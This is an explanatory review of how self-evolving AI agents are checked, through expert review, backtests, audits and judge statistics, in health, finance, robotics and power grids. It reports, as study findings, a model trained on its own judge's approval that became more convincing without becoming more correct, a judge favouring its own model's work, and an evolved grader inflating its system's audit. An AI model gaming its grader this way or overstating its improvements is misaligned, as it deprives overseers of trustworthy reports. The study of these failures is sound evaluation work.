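# Self-Evolving AI in Robotics, Healthcare, Finance and Power Systems: What Expert Review and Backtests Can Show

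## What is a self-evolving system, and why is running a test often not enough?

A self-evolving (or adaptive) AI system changes itself as it gains experience and keeps the changes, so it handles later cases differently from earlier ones. Most current examples are agents. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce both) running in a loop in which it can look things up, run software and act on the results. In a frozen system, by contrast, the weights, memory, skills and prompts stay the same in every case.

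Researchers first developed self-evolving agents mostly for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Research groups now apply the idea to medical records, financial analysis and robots, and have begun to build agents for power grids. In these fields, a check may be a doctor's opinion, a replay of old prices, a simulation or a small field trial. These checks are slower, and their results are more open to dispute.

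### What changes, when, and what decides

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving. First, the change must come from the agent's own attempts or from feedback on them. Second, the change must last and alter how the agent acts, so following an instruction for one conversation does not count. Third, the agent must have some way of starting its own learning, so a model that engineers retrain every year on data they picked is not self-evolving, however much it improves. Few systems fully meet the third condition, and the survey treats complete autonomy as an aspiration.

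*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, from changes to the harness, which is everything around the model. The harness includes the standing instructions (prompts), the memory of past cases, the tools, the skills (written procedures for a kind of task) and the workflow that orders the steps. Harness changes are usually quicker to make and easier to undo. A reviewer can also read a new memory entry and delete it, which nobody can do with a shift in several billion weights. Either kind of change can happen during a task or between tasks.

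Something then has to decide which changes to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines "better" as better according to some evaluator. A system's development signal is the score or feedback it uses to choose its changes. An audit is a separate evaluation, with tasks and a grader that played no part in that choice. A regression is a case that the system used to get right and now fails, which can happen even when its average performance improves. In nearly all the surveyed work, a program supplies the development signal and people review the outcomes.

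### One loop, step by step

Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalRSI*, trained an agent on MedAgentBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) in which the agent works with electronic health records. One kind of task asks it to find a patient's latest magnesium level from the past 24 hours and, if the level is low, to order a replacement dose that fits it. A round goes like this:

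1. The agent acts. It attempts the task for each patient with no special help. In one illustrative attempt it reads a value from three days earlier and fails to place an order that the patient needs.
2. It receives feedback. A grading program compares the attempt with a reference answer, which the agent never sees, and returns "solved" or "not solved" along with part credit for the checks that the attempt passed.
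3. It proposes a change. The same model, under a different prompt, reads a few failed and successful attempts and writes several candidate skills or tools. One candidate makes the 24-hour filter an explicit step.
4. It accepts or rejects. The agent attempts every task again with each candidate, and the candidate earns the difference between the new scores and the old ones. Memory holds one skill or tool per workflow, and a newcomer replaces it only by gaining more.
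5. It carries the change forward. The stored skill guides the agent on later patients, and a training step also adjusts the weights using the same attempts.

For the scoring in steps 2 and 4, let *r* be 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be the share of checks passed. The process score *μ* is 1 for a solved task and *c*/2 for an unsolved one, and the attempt's final score is *u* = (*r* + *μ*)/2. An attempt that fails but passes half its checks scores 0.125, against 1 for a success. The candidate's reward is the average difference between *u* with the candidate and *u* without it, minus a penalty term. Wang and colleagues compute that average separately for patients who need an order and patients who do not, then weight the two groups equally. Otherwise, a skill that amounted to "order nothing" could score well in any group of mostly healthy patients.

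The reject step matters because many of the changes an agent writes don't help. In the first five rounds, 29% of the harnesses that the agent wrote made it perform worse than it did with no harness, and even in the last five rounds 16% did. On SkillsBench, a benchmark that Chen, Wang and Qu cite, skills written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. A good change can also stop helping. Once the magnesium agent has learned to filter by date, it finds the right result but picks the wrong dose, which the date skill doesn't fix.

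Measuring what an agent gained from experience requires comparing it with an identical agent that does not retain what it learns. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put each of four agents through 120 financial tasks in three shuffled orders. It ran every order both with the agent keeping its lessons and with the agent's state wiped before each task. The agents scored 9 to 19 points higher on a 100-point scale when they kept their lessons.

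### A patch, a memo, a plan, a grasp and a switching order

The magnesium loop works only because a program can check the answer. A program can also check a coding agent's work. SWE-bench, a benchmark for these agents, takes the agent's patch (its proposed edit to the software) and runs the project's own tests on it. This is an executable check, meaning that a computer runs it and returns pass or fail without human judgement. Passing doesn't prove the patch is correct, because it may still break something that no test covers, but the check takes almost no effort to run and gives the same result each time.

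One FinEvo-Bench workflow involves credit memos, in which an analyst recommends for or against a loan. Its six borrowers include a sound manufacturing firm that wants working capital, a trading company in distress and a private business with gaps in its accounts. The procedure is the same for each, but the right conclusion varies, and many different memos could be good. Deng and colleagues therefore had financial experts write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. The rubric for this workflow has 27 criteria for the analysis and five for the quality of the report, and a model judge (an AI model that scores another system's output) applies it. Preparing the 120 tasks took about 1,200 person-hours, or ten hours each. The score measures the analysis, not whether the borrower repays.

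A treatment plan is even harder to test. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Each record shows what one oncologist chose, but another oncologist could have justified a different first treatment, and the record cannot show how the patient would have fared on it. So an AI model compares the agent's plan with the documented one and gives up to five points each for information gathering, treatment choice and reasoning. It gives substantial credit to clinically equivalent alternatives.

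It is easy to see whether a robot has grasped an object, but repeated testing is difficult. Each attempt takes time on a physical machine, sensors are noisy, and a bad attempt can damage the arm. A robot can't undo a collision the way a coding agent can discard a failed patch.

A switching order tells grid operators which breakers to open or close, for example to restore supply after a fault. Trashchenkov (2026) points out in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that a restoration plan can read well but cut off the wrong feeder, the line that supplies a group of customers. A person skimming the text, or a language model grading it, may well miss the error, which appears only when a program recalculates the network. Trashchenkov wrote such programs for 41 families of tasks, but they use compact calculations rather than full grid simulators.

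When a program can't settle whether a system's work is good, developers in these four sectors use other evidence. In expert review, qualified people in the field score or compare the system's work. A backtest runs a decision rule on historical data to estimate how it would have performed. The estimate suffers from look-ahead bias if the system uses information that wasn't yet available at the time. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the system's actions change the inputs it receives next, as they do in use. In shadow mode, the system runs on live cases, and staff record its outputs but do not act on them. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

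### The ladder of verification

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) arranges such checks on a ladder of five rungs. The paper presents MetaRSI-v1, a self-improving system tested on code and on science questions with fixed answers. Chen, Wang and Qu put formal proof at the top of a similar hierarchy, so the table adds it above Tan and colleagues' first rung.

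| Rung | Check | Example fields | What a pass can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Formal proof, checked by a program | Verified software, mathematics | Whether the proved statement is the one that mattered |
| 1 | Executable test or exact match | Software, science questions with fixed answers | Behaviour that the tests never reach |
| 2 | Simulation or numerical convergence | Circuits, structural design | Differences between the model and the world |
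| 3 | Reproduction of a reported result | Machine-learning research, computational biology | Whether the original result was right |
| 4 | A protocol carried out with an instrument | Laboratory chemistry, robotic manipulation | Conditions outside the trial |
| 5 | Expert rubric with no ground truth | Law, policy, history | Whether the experts are right |

The two orderings use different criteria. Chen, Wang and Qu rank signals by reliability, with a model's confidence in its own work at the bottom. In the Mirror Loop study, which they cite, models from three providers criticised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step at the third round made it rise again. Tan and colleagues' ladder goes from checks that a machine can easily do to work that no machine can check. A simulated grasp would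 therefore sit on rung 2 and a real one on rung 4, although the real one is much better evidence about the robot. It is easy to mistake a low rung number for a sign of strong evidence, when it only means that the check is easy to do.

### A census of 55 loops

Tan and colleagues used the ladder to find where researchers have built self-improvement loops. They started from three surveys and three community lists, covering papers from 2022 to August 2026. They included a system if it used evidence from its own runs to change its own data, harness or weights, if the next round started from the changed system, and if its paper reported a number on a named benchmark. Forty-five systems met these criteria. Some had closed loops in more than one field, making 55 loops in total over a list of 22 domains.

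Each domain's rung depends on how its practice benchmark works. Exam questions did not count, so health is on rung 5 even though medical exams have answer keys. The nine domains on rung 1 have 41 of the 55 loops. Rung 2 has ten loops, all in games and other simulated environments, and rung 3 has two. The nine domains on rungs 4 and 5 have only two between them, one in robotic manipulation and one in law, on the narrow task of classifying criminal charges. Across the 22 domains, the rank correlation between rung and number of loops is −0.75, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 would mean no relation.

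Tan and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that researchers go where models are already good, on the 17 domains that have a capability score. With capability held constant, the correlation between rung and loops is still −0.67. With the rung held constant, the correlation between capability and loops is +0.45 and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that "verification, not capability, sets the frontier". In economics, for example, models score 80.8% on exam questions, but there are no loops.

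The pattern is probably real, but the number isn't enough to establish it. It counts published loops, so it shows where researchers have worked. It doesn't measure how much any system improved, or whether a loop in a rung-5 field would fail if someone built it. The entry rule also favours the result, because a field without a convenient benchmark can hardly produce a paper that qualifies. The scores for capability, the rival explanation, use a 2026 model for software but the much older GPT-4o for history, health and economics, and poor measurement tends to make an explanation look weaker than it is. With only 17 domains, a correlation of +0.45 that misses statistical significance is far from evidence of no effect.

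Tan and colleagues assigned the rungs themselves and added four domains to hold systems they had already found. Those additions don't undermine the result, since the correlation recalculated from their table without them is −0.79. Leaving out the nine rung-1 domains weakens the correlation more, to about −0.50 over the other 13, so a good part of the headline figure comes from the contrast between fields with a free automatic check and all the others.

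For the four sectors, the gaps in the census matter more than the statistics. The census has no domain for finance or power grids. It records no loops in health, yet Wang and colleagues cite nine earlier papers on self-improving medical agents. Some of those may not meet the entry conditions. If all nine did and health stayed on rung 5, the correlation would drop to roughly −0.56.

Other surveys report the same tendency. *Agentic Evolution*, a review of about 300 papers by the Sico Team, finds the strongest results where an independent, deterministic verifier exists and diminishing returns where the system must rely on its own judgement. Chen, Wang and Qu also report it, calling it a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". These surveys draw on much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

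### How much of the work can a program check?

Each of the four sectors spans more than one rung. Health is on rung 5 in the census, but a program graded every magnesium order. In finance, working out an insurance payout is mostly arithmetic with deductibles and limits, while a credit recommendation is not. About half of Trashchenkov's power-grid checks are exact for the problem as he poses it, and the rest score a decision on a deliberately simplified network. Tan and colleagues accept that a rung-5 field may contain tasks that a machine can check, since their rung describes a field's practice as a whole.

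Researchers disagree about how much to rely on what a program can check. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a 2026 survey, notes that model judges and clinicians often disagree and argues for tying rewards to criteria that a program can verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that a measurable signal does not make the learned behaviour clinically appropriate. A drug may be the right choice only if the agent first checked kidney function, allergies and other medicines, but a grader that reads only the final order would give full marks to an agent that guessed correctly without checking. Engineers have run into the same problem. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for grid studies, agents differed in how they validated their findings and supported their reports, as well as in whether they found the most serious faults.

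Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues take a middle position. They treat verifiability as a matter of degree and give partial credit for the parts of a decision that a record can support. Measuring that degree would help settle the dispute. Tan and colleagues considered rating each domain by the share of its work that a machine can check, but gave up because nobody has published that figure for any of the 22 domains.

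## Why does a system that selects its own changes look better than it is?

A self-evolving system usually keeps changes that raise its score. Any score on a limited set of tasks reflects both ability and luck. A new prompt may happen to suit the fifty patients it was tested on, or a guess may turn out to be right. Choosing the highest of many scores tends to favor changes that were lucky, and because that luck doesn't carry over to new patients, the score overstates the system's ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize, and it can happen even when each measurement is unbiased.

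### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate the size of the effect for what they call a null loop. The loop scores its starting system and then *N* proposed changes, and it accepts a proposal whenever the score beats the best so far. None of the proposals makes any real difference. The score of a system *c* is

*r*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) + *e*(*c*),

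where *u* is true performance and *e* is error. In a null loop *u* never changes, so the scores differ only by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng assume that the errors are independent draws from one distribution.

The first proposal has a 1/2 chance of outscoring the starting system. The second is accepted only if its score is the highest of the three, which has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes after *N* proposals is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1), or about 4.2 for 99 proposals.

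If none of the *N* changes has a real effect, the final system still has the highest of *N* + 1 scores, while the starting system's expected score is only the average. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the expected reported gain is *σ* × *m*, where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* + 1 standard normal draws. For 100 draws, *m* is 2.51. A pass rate near 50% measured on 600 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the expected false gain is about 5 points. The log of such a run would show about four accepted improvements and a score that rose from, say, 60 to 65 without ever falling. An unbiased audit on fresh tasks would show an average gain of zero.

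The false gain grows slowly with the length of the search. Going from 99 proposals to 1,000 raises it only from 5 points to about 6.5. Cutting the test set from 600 tasks to 150 doubles the noise, which doubles the false gain from 5 points to 10. This is a problem in fields where an expert needs hours to write one task, because test sets there tend to be small.

Real loops can inflate scores by more or less than this model predicts. Candidates are usually rewrites of one system, tested on the same tasks, so much of the luck in their scores is shared, which reduces the inflation. If all of it were shared, every proposal would tie with the current system and the loop would accept nothing. But later proposals respond to earlier scores, which can fit them to the quirks of the test set and increase the inflation.

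The null loop is still a useful comparison for a real log. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites the code of an AI research agent. In eight days it made 99 proposals and accepted seven. By the formula above, a null loop would accept seven or more about 11% of the time, or somewhat less often here, because some proposals crashed and got no grade. Two further runs accepted four and two. The counts alone are compatible with luck. The grades don't rule out luck either. Srikanth and colleagues hid the grading data from the agent under test, but the loop used the grades to choose among agents, which makes them a development signal. The better evidence is that the final agent beat the starting one on four outside benchmarks that had no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

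### How large is the effect in practice?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a loop's score overstates its accuracy when small language models rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, scored them on a selection set that it reused throughout, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. They also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used. When the selection set had only 16 items, the loop's final score was between 13 and 20 points too high. With 256 items, the overstatement shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

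The illusion can sit on top of a real gain. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, with 16 validation items. On question sorting it reported a gain of 38.8 points when the real one was 19.2. On bank queries it reported 18.8, and the real gain was 1.2, which is within the noise. (GEPA's developers report their own results on separate tests, so this is a warning about the program's internal score and not about their published figures.)

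Large test sets greatly reduce the problem. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran 200-round loops in which a language model adjusted a program that predicts forest type from map data. Keeping the best candidate each round overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points out of about 7 with 2,000 test examples, and by 0.15 with 10,000. The individual changes were less trustworthy than the total gain, since nearly a fifth of those accepted brought no improvement or did harm.

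Shawn (2026) argues in *PACE* that a larger test set only postpones the problem, because the loop keeps making comparisons against the same noise. The forest experiment partly supports this. Across 30 runs, the system accepted 75 useless changes with 2,000 examples and 71 with 10,000, but the larger set reduced the overstatement of the final score by about two-thirds.

Sun and colleagues' acceptance rule, REUSE, gives the proposing model only the decision on each change, never the score. It also requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. REUSE accepted no useless changes and reached the same final performance with about 3 changes per run instead of 13. Having fewer changes would matter wherever a person has to review each one. But the rule needs a lot of data to detect a small improvement. Hu and Tang tried other strict rules with 16 and 64 items, and over whole runs none did better than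 simply keeping every change that improved the score. With only dozens of expert-written tasks, a more sophisticated acceptance rule probably can't make up for the missing data.

An audit can at least correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. Resolving a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. Deng and colleagues' financial tasks took ten hours each, so even 64 fresh ones would take 640 hours. Once developers use the audit set to pick the best version, it becomes part of the development signal and no longer gives an independent check. Traders who try many rules on the same price history have a similar problem and must correct for the number of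 trials.

Another check is a null control, in which researchers run the same procedure with shuffled feedback, or with a system that can't have changed, and measure the apparent gain. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated a frozen model twice. On 200 maths problems, it seemed to lose the ability to solve nine and gain the ability to solve six. On harder problems, they drew 128 answers to each, and the model solved 7 of the 25 problems that it had failed completely the first time. Each of the seven rested on one lucky answer, so requiring two correct answers seemed to fix the measure. But across 110 comparisons of the frozen model with itself, the false rate was still about 6%, so a single null run can mislead just as a single real run can.

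### New tasks, same judge

Testing on fresh tasks corrects for lucky scores but not for a grader's consistent bias. Suppose a model judge gives long, assured credit memos higher scores than their analysis deserves. A loop that learns from this judge will drift towards long, assured memos, and testing it on new borrowers won't expose the drift if the same judge does the scoring.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this by splitting the development error into a systematic bias *b* and luck *ε*, and by giving the audit a share of the same bias:

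- development score: *r* = *u* + *b* + *ε*
- audit score: *a* = *u* + *λb* + *ξ*

Here *ξ* is the audit's own luck, which averages zero for any system the loop might select. The number *λ* measures how much of the bias the audit grader shares. It is 1 for the same judge used in the same way and 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated. Subtracting the starting system's audit score from the final system's and taking averages gives

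audited gain = true gain + *λ* × (change in *b*).

The luck has dropped out and the bias has not. Adding more tasks only makes the audit more precise about the wrong number.

In the credit example, suppose the memos' true quality rises from 60 to 62 while the judge's bias in their favour rises from 1 point to 9.

| Who grades the audit on new borrowers | *λ* | Score at the start | Score at the end | Audited gain |
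|---|---|---|---|---|
| The development judge | 1 | 61 | 71 | 10 |
| A different model that shares half the bias | 0.5 | 60.5 | 66.5 | 6 |
| A grader with unrelated errors | 0 | 60 | 62 | 2 |

Using a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee a low *λ*. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a language model on maths questions by rewarding answers that the same model, acting as judge, accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by about 26 percentage points. Two judges from other developers, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers, with Gemma's rate rising by 15 points and Llama's by 9. Dividing each of these increases by the original judge's gives a *λ* of roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama.

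Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by suppressing its reasoning. When the model reasoned normally and got most answers right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was about 9 points instead of 74. The size of the effect therefore depends on the set-up, but judges probably share errors in other set-ups too. Zhou nearly eliminated the false passes by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing. That works when there is one correct answer to match, but a treatment plan or a credit memo doesn't have one.

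The panel that audits a system can also include the system's own evaluator. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its graders along with the agents that write papers and proofs. A panel that included the evolved grader rated the system's proof-writing agent above a human-engineered one. Without that grader, the two agents scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

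Estimating *λ* requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to *b*. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest an executable check of the same property, a fixed set of labelled cases, or a panel of experts with measured agreement. In much of medicine and finance, only the experts are available, and they too can favour a memo because it is well written.

### A better system, or a better way of improving it?

An audit with new tasks and an unrelated grader can show that the final system is better than the first. Researchers often want to claim more, and each further claim needs its own evidence.

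Showing that gains accumulate from round to round requires audits at several points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart traces, which cut its error on the feedback set from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. Its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and it got worse on three of the seven in the last round. An audit only at the end would have shown a substantial total gain but not how little the last round added.

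Another claim is that the gains recur when someone runs the whole loop again from the start. Testing one evolved system several times doesn't show this, because the lucky or unlucky choices were made while it evolved. The MedForge-RSI paper, which describes a system for detecting faked medical images, reports that the best single run often failed to repeat. If a system keeps changing after delivery, two hospitals that install it are in effect running the loop twice, and each will get its own result.

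The most ambitious claim is that the system has become better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the part that proposes changes the "improver". Bigger gains in later rounds don't show that the improver is better, because the system it works on has also changed. In their example, a system has two states, A and B, which both score zero, and any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. More runs wouldn't correct this error if each state were always paired with the same improver.

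*MedicalRSI* has a milder version of the problem. The share of the agent's harnesses that did harm fell over the rounds. The model may have become better at writing them, but the agent that used them had also changed, and the fall alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A swap test compares an early improver with a late one by giving both the same starting system and the same budget, then auditing what each produces. When Tan and colleagues did this with MetaRSI-v1, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Srikanth and colleagues compared an agent that AIDE² had discovered with one that people had engineered, using each to drive the loop three times. One scored 0.782 and the other 0.780, and they reported the test as inconclusive.

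A more common experiment runs the loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. It shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run. But the two runs soon reach different states, so it is again hard to separate the effect of the improver from the effect of the state. Most buyers of a medical or financial system have little need to separate them, since a loop with a fixed improver can still produce real gains that accumulate and recur.

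### What 114 papers report

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how often researchers provide these kinds of evidence. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. The phrase refers to systems whose improvements help them make further improvements. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 described a loop that someone had built and run, reported an experiment and claimed an improvement. Ninety of those 114 called their own system recursively self-improving.

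An AI assistant read each paper and proposed a code for every item, such as whether the test tasks had played any part in selection, with the supporting passage. A person who had not seen those codes then coded a random sample of 30 papers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing the source of each code, and sided with the person in 174 of them. One paper was later removed from the sample as ineligible. A separate blind coder checked the comparisons between improvers.

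| Claim | Evidence counted | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains accumulate | An audit at several rounds or checkpoints | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
| Gains recur | Two or more audited reruns of the full loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improver is better | A swap test at a matched budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |

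Of the 26 papers that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, but usually not one that would establish the claim. The other three, including AQuA, a trading-research agent, report none. Null controls appear in 17 of the 90 papers.

The 60% is probably too high. Among the 22 papers in the human-coded sample that call their own system recursively self-improving, ten (45%) tested on tasks unused for selection and three (14%) audited reruns. For all 29 papers left in the sample, the shares are 41% and 14%. The AI assistant and the person also agreed much less about unused tasks (0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than about audited reruns (0.87). The finding that few papers audited reruns is therefore firmer, although the 14% is imprecise because it rests on only three or four papers.

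In 65 of the 90 papers, a program, a simulator, a physical measurement or a set of labels could decide what was correct, and 57 of those papers relied on such a check alone for their audit. The other 25 dealt wholly or partly with open-ended work, so their choice of graders is the most relevant to fields without an automatic check. One used only human raters for its audit, four used a model judge from another family, and 15 used a mixture, such as labels plus a model judge or a panel that included the system's own evaluator. The remaining five had no audit beyond the development tasks. These counts record only the type of grader, and nobody has measured *λ* for the group.

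Twenty-four of the 114 papers report development gains that an audit confirmed only partly or not at all. In one of them, a robot's accepted skills never achieved the task. This count is not a failure rate, because some of the cases concern a discarded variant or a rival method, and 64 of the other 90 papers don't report development and audit scores in a way that would reveal a gap.

The census also doesn't cover self-improving systems in general. It relied on a search for one phrase, which misses researchers who describe the same kind of loop in other words. The literature it found is also very new, with 106 of the 173 records dating from September 2026 or later. Some reruns may have been done but not reported. As a partial check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 20 established works that another survey had picked as representative. Their own search had found only two of these. Nine of the 20 tested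 on tasks that weren't used for selection and five audited reruns, which is close to the pattern in the newer papers.

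## What does expert review measure, and when can it be trusted?

Experts can review a treatment plan or a credit memo in several ways, and a good result in one doesn't imply a good result in another.

### Four review designs

In a blind paired comparison, an expert ranks two or more pieces of work on the same task without being told who or what made them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this design on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals from each occupation compared AI work with a human colleague's, and the best model's work won or tied 47.6% of the time. Each comparison took over an hour. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, evaluating one model would take about 2,000 expert hours if the graders made every comparison separately.

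Comparison suits a self-evolving system because an expert can judge the versions before and after a change side by side. But the preferred version may still be unusable, and blinding is imperfect. Although Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Rubric scoring grades each piece of work separately. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had experts grade financial models, the spreadsheets that analysts build to value a company or plan a takeover. Their rubrics have up to 140 criteria and deduct more for mistakes that would take longer to fix. Grading took over 2.5 hours per task, so the experts covered only 10 of the 25 tasks. Human analysts averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Opus 4.6 61.8%. The graders also judged that one of the ten human spreadsheets, two of GPT-5.4's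 and six of Opus 4.6's would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. Those counts are probably more informative to a manager than the percentages.

In panel adjudication, several people score the same case independently, and then another reader or a discussion settles their disagreements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did this when they coded papers for their census. Each case ends up with one label, so a narrow majority looks the same as a unanimous verdict unless someone keeps the original votes.

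In the last design, a reviewer reads each proposed skill or memory entry, usually with some test results, and decides whether the system may use it. This is harder than marking finished work because the reviewer has to predict how an instruction will affect future cases.

### How to measure agreement

Researchers usually defend expert scores by showing that the experts agreed. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can mislead when nearly all the work is good, because two reviewers who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if they pick their few failures at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

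*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each reviewer passes work. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each grade 100 answers from a mixed batch and 100 from a mostly good one.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly good batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 45 | 88 |
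| Both fail it | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first doctor passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second doctor passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the second batch, 12 answers got a fail from at least one doctor, but only two got a fail from both. The 90% agreement rate doesn't show how rarely the doctors agreed on a fail, which is what matters if the review is meant to catch bad answers. As a system improves, its results will move from the first column towards the second, so kappa can fall even if the reviewers are no worse.

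The same thing happens in real data where most answers are bad instead of good. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed with each other on 89.1% of answers from a small model that was right only 13.6% of the time, and on 82.9% of answers from a larger model in the same family. But kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 versus 0.66).

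For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its absolute-agreement form, it is the variance between the pieces of work divided by the total variance, which also includes differences between the raters and leftover error. Suppose an expert gives three memos 60, 70 and 80, and a model judge gives them 70, 80 and 90. An ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1, but the ICC is 0.67 because the judge scores every memo 10 points too high. If the expert's scores were 50, 70 and 90 and the judge was still 10 points too high, the ICC would rise to 0.89 because the memos differ more, even though the judge is no more accurate. An ICC therefore means little without the typical gap in points between the raters.

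Neither statistic uses any information about what happened to the patient or the borrower. Two analysts who trust the same overstated accounts will agree to approve the same bad loan. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) makes the same point about four model judges, which could agree with each other and still be wrong. On 50 answers to questions that lacked needed information, the stricter clinician rated 52% appropriate, and each judge gave a figure 14 to 32 points higher. The clinicians also differed among themselves, and the gap was weaker against the most lenient of them. There was no recorded outcome to show which clinician was right.

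### Where experts disagree

How often experts agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time. In GDPval, human graders agreed 71% of the time. The MKA raters checked narrow criteria about facts, figures and structure, whereas the GDPval graders chose between whole deliverables and could consider style and relevance.

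Narrow criteria still depend on judgement, because someone has to choose them. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators wrote their own rubrics for ten pieces of work on business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by 3.6 on average. Fewer than half of the annotators' pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Near-perfect agreement on a fixed rubric shows that the rubric is clear, but another expert might have written a different one.

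*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagree, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians, such as how harshly they marked, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

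Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds that reviewers would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This is useful because test designers can supply missing context, but these flaws explain only about 3% of the variation.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Part of that pattern follows from the method, since Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same votes, but a weaker version remained when they corrected for this. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) followed an AI clinical note-writing tool through seven experiments. As the notes improved and scores bunched near the maximum, the clinicians' median rank agreement (1 would mean identical rankings) fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43. Experts can be good at telling a poor system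 from a decent one without being able to tell whether the latest change helped.

### Can a model judge stand in for the expert?

A model judge costs little and can apply one rubric to thousands of outputs, and its judgments are often close to those of experts. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. For MKA's grader, agreement with humans reached 96.2%. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a finance benchmark, agreement (kappa) between model judges and three financial professionals ranged from 0.64 to 0.84.

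An AI judge's scores follow experts' scores more closely when it has a detailed rubric. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, the correlation between the two was 0.20 when the judge had only a rough scoring guide and 0.62 when it had the expert rubric. Even with that rubric, the judge consistently overrated the AI-built spreadsheets, and it showed signs of favouring work by its own underlying model.

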